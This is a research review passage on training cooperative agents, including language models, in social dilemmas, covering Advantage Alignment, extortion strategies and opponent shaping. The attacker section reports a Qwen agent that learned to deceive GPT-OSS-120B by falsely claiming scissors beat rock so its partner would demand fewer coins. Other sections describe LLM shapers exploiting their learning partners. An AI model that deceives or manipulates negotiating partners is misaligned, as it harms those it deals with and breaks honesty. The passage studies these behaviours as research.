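In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) tried to reduce this noise in teams of language models. Each agent answers the same question, a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. Because the agents share a goal, the study doesn't test ways to prevent exploitation.

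Giving every agent the shared reward trains the team in the right direction on average, but adds random variation from all the other agents to each agent's update. Giving the reward only to the agent whose answer was picked creates a conflict that isn't in the task. Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's otherwise.

| Correct answers | Shared reward, on average | Agent 1's reward if only the picked agent is paid | Agent 1's contribution |
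|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1's | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2's | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

Agent 1's contribution is the team's expected reward minus what the team would get without agent 1. When both answers are correct, agent 1 adds nothing, yet it earns 0.8 by being picked. It can therefore gain by being picked over a partner whose answer is just as good.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting from the shared reward any quantity that doesn't depend on an agent's own answer changes the noise in that agent's training but not the average direction. One such quantity is the team's reward without the agent, but it has to be estimated, which adds noise of its own.

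They measured this with small Llama models on school mathematics problems, using the average squared size of an agent's update relative to its value under shared reward. This ratio was 0.37 when the exact contribution was used. When the contribution was estimated from rewards observed in training, the ratio was 1.9 early on and 15.4 later, because the estimate divides by the router's probability of picking an answer, which becomes tiny once the router is confident. A "hybrid" signal that avoids this division gave a ratio of 0.73.

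With three agents, the less noisy hybrid signal didn't improve training more than the alternatives. Over seven runs, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the hybrid signal, 4.6 with shared reward and 3.4 with the noisier estimate. The researchers had registered four predictions about this training, and all four failed. Shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid signal, so there was little noise to remove.

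With nine agents, a contribution signal did help. The researchers gave identical copies of an agent different training signals within the same team. At the three lower learning rates, the copy trained on contributions was more accurate after training than the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At twice the learning rate used with three agents, 4 of 10 copies trained on shared reward lost more than five percentage points of accuracy, while none of those trained on contributions did.

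The two experiments differed in more than team size. The nine-agent test used a different estimate of the contribution and a router that picked answers at random. Random picking also removes the incentive to compete for selection. With it, rewarding only the picked agent did nearly as well as the contribution signal, which did better in 21 of 30 comparisons, a difference that could be chance.

In Cleanup, the corresponding signal would be the group's total payoff minus an estimate of the total without the agent. It could reward an agent for cleaning that fed the others, while being less affected by their luck. But the language models shared one reward, whereas Cleanup's agents have separate payoffs, which a designer can add up only if they are comparable.

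## Language models trained in social dilemmas with Advantage Alignment

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) paired language models in social dilemmas and gave each its own payoff, whereas Ben-Gal and Tong's models all earned the same reward. Unlike the small networks in most of the experiments so far, language models have already learned from human text and from training to follow instructions, and they often cooperate from the start. Piche and colleagues wanted to know whether this prior learning keeps the models from becoming greedy when they are trained selfishly.

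### Three games and a split rule

One of the games is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of this game, so the researchers removed its name and called the moves A and B.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in every round. Each agent values every item of a given kind at either 1 or 10. The agents can see each other's values, which differ for at least one kind of item but add up to the same total for both. Without talking first, each agent demands a number of hats, books and balls.

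In Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins without knowing what the coins are worth. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each agent sends the other one message, and then both make their demands. After the round, both see the hands and the demands, so an agent can punish a liar later.

Both splitting games use the same rule. If the demands add up to ten or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise the agents share the items in proportion to their demands. An agent that demands p coins while its partner demands q therefore gets

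10p/max(10, p + q).

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) added this split rule to an older negotiation game in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. In the older game, agents got nothing unless they agreed. With the rule, every round produces a payoff to learn from.

If both agents in Trust-and-Split demand all ten coins, they get five each. Those five coins are worth 50 points to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each agent averages 27.5 if it has the winning hand half the time. If the agent with the losing hand demands nothing, the other gets 100, and each averages 50. Demanding everything still gives an agent the higher payoff in any single round, but an agent with the losing hand gains only 5 points by doing so, while its partner loses 50.

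### Selfish training and summed rewards

Piche and colleagues first trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families using naive multi-agent reinforcement learning. Every family learned to play greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the payoff from mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing into it, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and moved directly to greedy play. The agents in Trust-and-Split had the information they needed to cooperate, because they told each other the truth about their hands, but they then demanded every coin.

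The researchers also trained agents on the sum of both payoffs, which requires the payoffs to be comparable. In Trust-and-Split, these agents averaged 49.9 with one another, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents, their average fell by 32.4 to 17.5, while the greedy agents got 50.6, only 0.7 more than the cooperative agents got with one another.

An agent that demands all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing hand would average 25 against a greedy partner. Agents trained on the sum averaged less, so they must sometimes have given up coins with a winning hand. Duque and colleagues had seen the same weakness in small networks, which kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. Training on the sum doesn't reward an agent for punishing a greedy partner if doing so lowers the total.

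### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Opponent shaping gives an agent a selfish reason to make its cooperation conditional. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with LOLA. A naive learner adjusts its policy to do better against its partner's current policy. A LOLA learner adjusts its policy to do better after the partner has taken one naive learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, Δθ₂ is the partner's predicted step and V₁ is the learner's return, it maximises

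V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).

The partner's learning step depends on θ₁, because the partner learns from how the LOLA learner responds to its moves. If the LOLA learner cooperates only with cooperators, the partner's next step is towards cooperation, which benefits the LOLA learner. LOLA training therefore favours policies that make cooperation worthwhile for the partner.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When LOLA had to estimate its gradients from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, its average fell to −1.17. A LOLA learner paired with a naive one averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54, so either agent in a naive pair would score higher by switching to LOLA.

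LOLA also requires access to the partner's parameters. When Foerster and colleagues replaced these with estimates based on the partner's moves, the share of collected coins that matched the agent's own colour fell from about 80% to about 60% in the coin-collecting game. They attribute the drop to errors in the estimates.

Two LOLA learners also model each other incorrectly, because each assumes the other is a naive learner (*COLA*, 2022). According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), LOLA can fail because each agent acts as if the other will comply. LOLA's computational requirements are also a problem for language models. Piche and colleagues say these requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters.

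As Duque and colleagues explain, *LOQA* (2024) assumes that the partner tends to choose moves with higher expected returns, and calculates how the agent's own behaviour changes those returns instead of simulating a learning step. They simplified this further into Advantage Alignment, whose shaping term multiplies one agent's advantages by the other's. They prove that *LOQA* uses the same product apart from a scaling factor, and that LOLA uses a similar one under a technical condition on how the parameters determine the policy.

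### What the update rewards

An agent's advantage in a round is how much better its return from that round onwards is than the return expected before the moves. Let Alice's advantage in round t be Aₜ and Bob's be Bₜ. Naive training makes Alice's move in round t more likely if Aₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …).

We can call this number the credit for Alice's move. Its parts work as follows.

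- Aₜ is Alice's own advantage, so she still learns from her own payoff.
- The sum in brackets adds up Alice's advantages in earlier rounds. It is positive if she has done better than expected so far. The discount γ, which is less than 1, gives older rounds less weight.
- Bₜ is positive if the current round turns out well for Bob.
- β is the shaping weight. At zero, only naive training remains.

If Alice has done well so far, the shaping term is positive when her move helps Bob and negative when it hurts him. If she has done badly, the signs reverse, so training raises the probability of moves that hurt Bob.

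Take a prisoner's dilemma with two rounds in which both players still choose their moves at random, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Alice expects 2.25 per round, the average of 3, 0, 5 and 1, so her advantage in round 1 is her payoff minus 2.25. If she cooperates in round 2, her payoff is on average 0.75 lower than expected, and Bob's is 1.75 higher. Her average credit for cooperating in round 2 is therefore

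−0.75 + 0.9 × 1.75 × 0.9 × A₁.

| Outcome of round 1 | Alice's payoff | Her advantage A₁ | Credit for cooperating in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Alice exploits Bob | 5 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bob exploits Alice | 0 | −2.25 | −3.94 |
| Both defect | 1 | −1.25 | −2.52 |

The credit for defecting has the same size but the opposite sign. Training therefore makes Alice more likely to cooperate if Bob cooperated in round 1 and more likely to defect if he defected, as in tit-for-tat. Naive training would give cooperation a credit of −0.75 in every row.

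The update produces tit-for-tat here without directly testing whether Bob cooperated, because Alice gets more than her average of 2.25 exactly when he does. Her credit for cooperating is highest after she has exploited him, because exploiting him gives her the highest payoff. In longer games, Duque and colleagues found that small networks trained this way also came close to tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues prove that Advantage Alignment doesn't move agents away from a Nash equilibrium. At an equilibrium, all the moves an agent uses are equally good for it, so both parts of the credit are zero. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so once both agents always defect, the shaping term does not push them towards cooperation. They have to learn conditional cooperation before they settle into constant defection.

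### How the trained agents treat different partners

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, using eight random seeds. They trained only a small set of added parameters, and the same model played both roles. In half of the games, the agent's partner was an earlier copy of itself, drawn from a buffer. Every game lasted ten rounds, though the researchers report that random lengths made no difference.

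In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents averaged a payoff of 2.96 per round when playing one another, close to the 3 they would get from full cooperation. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and then defected. The next table gives average payoffs per round in the splitting games, listing the first-named agent's payoff first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are the agents trained on summed rewards, and the greedy agents are those trained naively.

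| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 / 82.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

In Split No-Comm, the average of 109.8 is about 86% of the best possible average of 127.5 each. Greedy agents gain little from meeting an Advantage Alignment agent. In Trust-and-Split, they get 30.0, less than the 41.6 that Advantage Alignment agents get with each other.

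In each of these two games, the average includes two seeds out of eight that ended in greedy play. If those two seeds earned the same payoffs as ordinary greedy agents, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and about 46 in Trust-and-Split when playing copies of themselves.

The same adjustment changes how we should read the results against cooperators. Piche and colleagues describe their agents as partly exploiting cooperators in both games. In Trust-and-Split, the two failed runs may account for most of this, since without them the agents and the cooperators would have got about 43 each. In Split No-Comm, the other six agents would still have got about 131 and their partners about 114. This is exploitation by our earlier definition, because two cooperators would have got 127.5 each. The agents still learn from their own payoffs, so they have no reason to hold back against a partner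 that never punishes greed.

Prompting wasn't a good substitute for training. When Piche and colleagues instructed the untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it did so in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the splitting games.

### An attacker trained against a fixed partner

A policy that does well against the greedy agents in a test can still have a weakness that a learning opponent would find. Piche and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by training a Qwen agent naively against a partner that didn't learn.

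The first partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which played Trust-and-Split at its low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit it, and the Qwen agent's payoff kept rising while its partner's kept falling. In some games, the Qwen agent claimed that scissors beat rock, which made it seem to value the coins more, and told its partner to ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and used its reasoning for arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, had a similar result after about 150 steps.

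When the fixed partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the attacker learned to cooperate. Being greedy didn't earn it more, because its partner responded by withdrawing cooperation. In one sample game with such an agent, Bob makes a greedy demand, Alice responds with one of her own, and she cooperates again after Bob does.

The comparison doesn't show that Advantage Alignment generally makes a model harder to exploit than a larger one. The Advantage Alignment agent had trained on Trust-and-Split, where it could learn which hand wins and what greedy partners do, while GPT-OSS-120B had no training on the game and little room to reason. A fairer test would use a large model that had practised the game or could reason for longer. The comparison also covers only the strategies that one learning method found, and Piche and colleagues offer no guarantee against the worst possible opponent.

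### What each part of the training contributes

Piche and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and measured the average payoff per round in self-play. They ran each ablation with three seeds.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
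| Without the shaping term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the shaping term, agents became greedy in every game, even though they still played against earlier versions of themselves. Playing against earlier versions was therefore not enough to produce cooperation, although playing with a more varied pool of partners can be.

In Split No-Comm, agents needed both the shaping term and earlier versions of themselves as partners. Piche and colleagues explain that older partners prevent training from collapsing onto a single recent policy. This fits the theorem on Nash equilibria. Once a pair has settled on mutual greed, training doesn't push either agent to change, but an older partner may still respond to cooperation.

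Three runs are few for a method that fails in about a quarter of its runs. If each run had a 25% chance of turning greedy, all three would succeed 42% of the time, so the result of 42.1 in Trust-and-Split doesn't show that earlier versions are unnecessary there. All three would fail less than 2% of the time, so the drops to 82.7 and 27.0 are unlikely to be due to chance.

In the failed runs, the probabilities that the model assigned to its outputs during play also diverged from those used in the training updates. The updates became unreliable, and the model's language drifted until it often broke the required answer format. Piche and colleagues don't establish whether this technical problem caused the greed.

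The method didn't transfer directly to a second model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, and with all three seeds its outputs became much more random after about 400 steps and then malformed. They hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so better ones might work, but the positive results come only from the Qwen-2.5 family.

### Luck with the hands

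The group baseline has a large effect in Trust-and-Split because the payoffs are noisy. When two agents cooperate, an agent receives 100 with a winning hand and 0 with a losing hand. If the game deals the hands independently in each round, an agent's total over ten rounds has a standard deviation of about 158 from the hands alone. One greedy demand with a losing hand gains only 5. Comparing 64 games with that demand to 64 games without it would estimate this gain with a standard error of about 28, more than five times the gain itself.

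Piche and colleagues therefore play several games with the same random seed, so that the agents get the same hands in each game. To estimate an agent's advantage in a round of one game, they take its return from that round onwards and subtract the average of the corresponding returns in the other games with that seed. An agent that got a bad series of hands is then compared only with agents that got the same series. Every training update thus uses the same pairing that reduced the number of episodes needed to test a proposed change. Pairing makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because the environment adds no randomness in that game.

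Reducing noise matters more in Advantage Alignment than in naive training because the shaping term multiplies two advantage estimates. If each has the wrong sign 20% of the time and the errors are independent, their product has the wrong sign 32% of the time. In Trust-and-Split without shared seeds, the errors aren't independent, because a good hand for Alice is a bad hand for Bob, so luck pushes their advantage estimates in opposite directions whatever they do.

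The group baseline doesn't remove all noise. The games in a group have the same hands, but their histories differ because the models sample their messages and demands. If Bob turned hostile in round 2 of one game, Alice's later returns in that game will be below the group average even when she plays well. This adds noise to her selfish credit but doesn't bias it, because the other games' returns don't depend on her move. Shared seeds also require a simulator, since a company whose agents negotiate with real customers can't replay a negotiation with the same luck.

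If noise remains in the payoffs, an agent can also learn to punish a partner who cooperated. Suppose mutual cooperation in our two-round example pays Alice either 1 or 5 with equal chance. If she sees only the moves, her credit for cooperating in round 2 still averages 0.31 after mutual cooperation, because good and bad luck cancel over many games. If she also sees her payoff, she learns a separate response to each amount. Her credit for cooperating is 3.15 after a 5 but −2.52 after a 1, so she learns to defect after bad luck, because the update counts her low payoff as bad treatment even though Bob cooperated.

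Piche and colleagues didn't test this kind of noise or make moves fail at a known rate, the condition under which tit-for-tat loses a quarter of its payoff.

### What happens when the partner's payoffs change scale

We can read the effect of a change of unit directly from the formula. Multiplying Bob's payoffs by a positive number c multiplies Bₜ by c, so Alice's credit becomes

Aₜ + (cβ)γBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …).

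This is the credit she would have had with Bob's original payoffs and a shaping weight of cβ. The sign of the shaping term stays the same, but its size relative to Alice's own advantage changes. Multiplying Alice's payoffs by c instead increases both parts of her credit by the same factor, which acts like a larger learning rate. Multiplying both agents' payoffs by c increases the shaping term by a factor of c² and Alice's own advantage by a factor of c, so the weight again acts like cβ.

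In the two-round example, changing the unit in which we record Bob's payoffs changes Alice's credit for cooperating, even though the game stays the same. If the unit is ten times as large, Bob's numbers shrink to a tenth, and Alice's credit is −0.64 after mutual cooperation and −0.36 after she has exploited Bob. It is also negative after the other two outcomes, so training pushes her towards defection after all four. If the unit is instead a tenth of its original size, Bob's numbers are ten times larger, Alice's credit after mutual cooperation is 9.9, and her own loss of 0.75 hardly matters.

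The shaping weight strongly affects behaviour. Duque and colleagues varied it in Commons Harvest, the game with regrowing apples. With a weight of 0.5, most agents ate apples as fast as they could. With a weight of 1, they guarded their own bushes and ate with some restraint, and this policy did best in tests with greedy strangers. With a weight of 2, they took turns around the bushes and left some apples to regrow. These agents had the highest total payoff when playing each other, but greedy agents could exploit them. Changing the unit of payoff by a factor of two could therefore move an agent from one of these behaviours to another.

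Piche and colleagues also chose a different weight for each game, 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split. They report that agents become greedy when the weight is too small. When it is too large, agents can increase the shaping term by making their own advantages negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

Piche and colleagues' training doesn't correct for a difference in units between agents. They divide payoffs by a constant (5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 in the splitting games), but they use the same constant for both agents. They then subtract the group average from each return without dividing by the standard deviation, so the factor c stays in the update.

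The games also give both agents payoffs on matching scales. In Split No-Comm, the total value of the items is the same for both agents in every round, and in Trust-and-Split, each agent is equally likely to value the coins at 10. The experiments therefore don't test how the method would work when payoffs can't be compared, such as when one agent earns dollars and the other saves minutes.

Dividing each agent's advantages by their own standard deviation would remove the dependence on units. But it would treat both agents' stakes as equal, as the equal shares of strong votes do in Klein and colleagues' negotiations.

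Alice's training also requires Bob's payoffs, because it uses his advantages. These are available when one developer trains both agents in a simulator. Duque and colleagues made the agents' values public in their negotiation game because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair edge over selfish learners. The finished policy doesn't need this information, so it can play against strangers. But if separate developers had to report their agents' payoffs during training, one could multiply its reported payoffs by ten and change how strongly the other developer's agent learned to reward and punish.

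Piche and colleagues tested only games with two players. Duque and colleagues' version for more players replaces Bob's advantage with the sum of all the other agents' advantages, so the partner with the largest numbers has the most influence on the total. Alice's past advantages also combine the effects of all her partners' actions. If Bob treats her badly and Carol treats her well, the shaping term gives her the same incentive to help or hurt either of them by a given amount, so it can't by itself teach her to punish Bob and spare Carol.

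The version of Advantage Alignment for more than two players worked in Commons Harvest, a game with seven agents whose payoffs were all measured in apples. Duque and colleagues put five copies of the best agent from ten training runs in a game with two unfamiliar, greedy agents. The copies scored 1.63 on average, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is a baseline trained at length to exploit others. The best of the other methods scored 0.94.

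## Training against a varied pool of partners

Advantage Alignment has a special update rule and needs the partner's payoffs during training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary learning rules, which use only an agent's own payoff, and changed the mix of training partners. The agents learned to cooperate with one another in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers' explanation relies on extortion, a way of making a partner cooperate on unequal terms.

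### How extortion works

An extortion strategy has a probability of cooperating for each possible outcome of the last round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that a player can choose these probabilities so that, whatever the partner does, the long-run average payoffs satisfy

u₁ − P = χ(u₂ − P).

Here u₁ is the extortioner's average payoff, u₂ is the partner's, P is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is a factor greater than 1. For every point the partner gains over mutual defection, the extortioner gains χ points.

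*Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hao, Li and Zhou, 2018) shows why this is possible. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the change in each round is the extortioner's probability of cooperating next minus its last move. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the share of rounds in which it cooperates can't keep rising or falling. If the extortioner makes each change proportional to (its own payoff − P) − χ × (the partner's payoff − P), that quantity must also average zero, which gives the relation above.

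With our usual payoffs and a factor of 3, dividing the quantity by 26 gives a workable set of probabilities.

| Last round | The quantity | Probability that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 0.85 |
| The partner exploited the extortioner | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 0.50 |
| The extortioner exploited the partner | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 0.27 |
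| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The next table shows the average payoffs when the partner cooperates at a fixed rate.

| How often the partner cooperates | Partner's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A partner that learns from its own payoff will therefore move towards always cooperating. It then earns 1.91, which is more than 1 but much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Hao and colleagues saw this in a simulation where a Q-learner faced a fixed strategy of this kind. As the learner raised its own payoff, it raised the other player's even more.

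The partner could refuse, which *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) compares to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. In our example, a partner that defects forever gives up 0.91 a round and reduces the extortioner's payoff by 2.73. It is unclear whether people give in. According to *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), the only earlier laboratory test seemed to contradict Press and Dyson's prediction, possibly because the participants had too little opportunity to learn.

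Extortion also fails against another extortioner. If both players use a factor of 3, each one's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's, so both gains are zero. Hao and colleagues ran a tournament of 23 strategies in which an extortioner with a factor of 2 won 19 matches but tied with unconditional defection for the lowest average payoff. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) notes that extortioners do badly in evolving populations unless the population is very small.

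### Half the games against random strategies

Weis and colleagues trained agents in games of 100 rounds. Each round paid both players 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and didn't tell the agent which kind of partner it had.

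The agents were small neural networks that could base each move on the whole game so far. This let them adapt to a partner during a game even though their parameters didn't change, which is called in-context learning. For example, an agent could respond differently to a long run of defections than to a long run of cooperation.

The study trained agents with either A2C, a standard form of naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, or Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict the agent's moves, observations and payoffs. Before each move, a PPI agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then favours the move with the higher predicted payoff. The researchers repeatedly collected new games and retrained the network on all the games so far. With both methods, learning agents came to cooperate with one another, on average over ten runs.

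Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead.

- **Identifying the partner in advance.** At the start of each game, the agent received the probabilities of a fixed partner, or a row of zeros if the partner was another learner.
- **Removing the fixed strategies.** Agents trained only with another learner. For PPI, the researchers also replaced the initial training data, which came from games between random fixed strategies, with random sequences of moves.

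The first result is more surprising because the agents met the same partners as before. It probably happens because the label lets one network learn two separate ways of playing. What the network learns from fixed partners then no longer affects how it treats learners, and its games against learners become ordinary selfish training. Recognising another learner removed cooperation here, whereas strategies in the Moran process described earlier cooperated because they could recognise their own kind. This could matter in practice because agents may often know which company or model they are dealing with.

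### From adaptation to mutual extortion

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation with a chain of steps, adapted from earlier work by Meulemans and colleagues, and tested each one separately.

They began by training a PPI agent only against the fixed strategies. In test games against particular strategies, it quickly found the best reply during the game, which is usually defection. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. If a partner reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating therefore benefits the agent only if it raises the partner's probability of cooperating next by more than one half. When the partner's probabilities of cooperating after each of the agent's two moves are drawn at random, this happens one time in eight. The fixed strategies thus teach agents to look for partners that reciprocate, but give them little direct practice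 in cooperating.

The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt, steering it into cooperating on unequal terms. The PPI extortioner averaged about 0.9 a round, more than its partner got but slightly less than the 1 that each would get from full mutual cooperation. An A2C agent trained against a frozen A2C agent got about 1.25, apparently with a more irregular strategy.

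Finally, the researchers took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each agent's attempts to extort the other made it more cooperative during a game. Training then reinforced this change, and the PPI agents ended up cooperating. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

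Because the mixed pool includes fixed strategies, agents must keep adapting, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners. Early in training, learners tried to extort each other at the start of a game and then became more cooperative as the game went on.

Two extortioners with fixed probabilities would have stayed in mutual defection, so the last step depends on both agents adapting. We can see the incentives by letting each player in our example either extort with a factor of 3 or give in by always cooperating.

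| | Column extorts | Column gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Row extorts** | 1, 1 | 3.73, 1.91 |
| **Row gives in** | 1.91, 3.73 | 3, 3 |

If both extort, either one gains by giving in, which explains why learners leave mutual defection. But if Column gives in, Row does better by extorting. Without randomisation, the only stable outcomes are the two in which exactly one player extorts, as with the stubborn and flexible agents in the concert game. These incentives alone therefore don't explain why two learners end up cooperating on equal terms. Agents that adapt have more than these two options, since they can withdraw their cooperation when a partner takes too much. The two agents in the experiment also began with the same kind of policy. It would be useful to know what happens when one adapts faster or has had more practice at extortion.

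Weis and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, PPI's training loop has at least one point where it can settle. The proof doesn't establish that agents cooperate at that point.

### Language models that shape their partners

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests a one-sided shaping method, ShapeLLM, with a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. A shaper plays five consecutive 20-round games against a naive learner. The learner updates its parameters after each game, while the shaper updates only after all five, using its total payoff. The shaper can therefore benefit from giving up some payoff early if this changes what its partner learns. Its prompt contains the latest moves and a count of each outcome so far, including outcomes from before the partner's updates.

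The table shows average payoffs per round after training, over five runs with a shaper and five or ten without one.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

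In this prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5. Even the harshest extortioner would get at most 3.67, because its partner can guarantee itself at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper's partner got only 0.10, far less than that. The partner also lost nearly every round of matching pennies, in which one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Choosing heads or tails at random would have guaranteed it an average of 0. In these two games, the shaper exploited weaknesses in how its partner learned, as well as its partner's self-interest. The partner may have almost stopped trying the moves that would have helped it.

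In chicken, by contrast, the partner's behaviour made sense. Each player can swerve or go straight, and each gets −5 if both go straight. The shaper learned to go straight, so its partner's best reply was to swerve and get 1.

The shaper exploited its partner in the prisoner's dilemma whether the partner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. When a naive learner also received a count of the outcomes in the current game, both players still ended up with 1.00, so the extra information alone didn't produce the exploitation.

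Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where players get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. Without a shaper, in nine runs out of ten the players settled on the safer choice of hunting hares, which gives them 1 each when both do it. With a shaper, both learned to hunt stags.

Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's goal to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so it no longer gained by exploiting a cooperator. Its partner still gained by exploiting one, and two naive learners with the same payoffs defected, but the shaper led its partner to cooperate. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs failed because the shaper then cooperated while its partner defected.

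These experiments support the claim that extortion-like behaviour can emerge when one agent learns to influence another. They don't test whether mutual extortion leads to cooperation, because no shaper trained against another shaper.

### Different units and misread moves

The extortion factor depends on the units of payoff. If we record the partner's payoffs in a unit one tenth as large, they become ten times bigger, and the same behaviour has a factor of 0.3 instead of 3. The partner now appears to gain more than the extortioner, but its incentive to give in hasn't changed. We can still recognise the exploitation without a common scale, because the extortioner gets more than it would under mutual cooperation and its partner gets less.

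A unit error matters more if a player uses the formula to choose its probabilities. An extortioner that aims for a factor of 3 using the partner's inflated numbers enforces a factor of 30 in the original unit. A partner that always cooperates then gets 1.11, while the extortioner gets 4.26.

Mixed-pool training avoids this problem because no agent uses its partner's payoffs. The unit used for an agent's own payoffs may still matter. In the mixed pool, A2C normalises its estimates of how much better or worse a move was than expected, which removes most of the unit's effect. PPI instead multiplies an agent's predicted payoff by a fixed constant before choosing a move, so making the payoffs ten times larger has the same effect on that choice as making the constant ten times larger.

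Noise limits extortion in a different way. Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014), in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, studied games in which players sometimes misread each other's moves. Without errors, an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, but sometimes cooperates after exploiting its partner, to reward the partner's cooperation. If it can't reliably tell these two outcomes apart, it can't do both. The researchers prove that the original form of extortion is then impossible, but that a weaker form can survive:

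u₁ − (P + Δ) = χ[u₂ − (P + Δ)],

where Δ is greater than zero. The extortioner still gains χ points for each point its partner gains, but it no longer always comes out ahead. Suppose χ is 3, Δ is 0.5, and the average payoffs for the four outcomes are still 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner gets 3.55 and the partner 2.18. If the partner always defects, the extortioner gets 0.92 and the partner 1.31, so refusing now costs the partner less and leaves it ahead. As errors become more common, fewer combinations of χ and Δ are possible. In one example with low noise, no factor below 1.78 worked.

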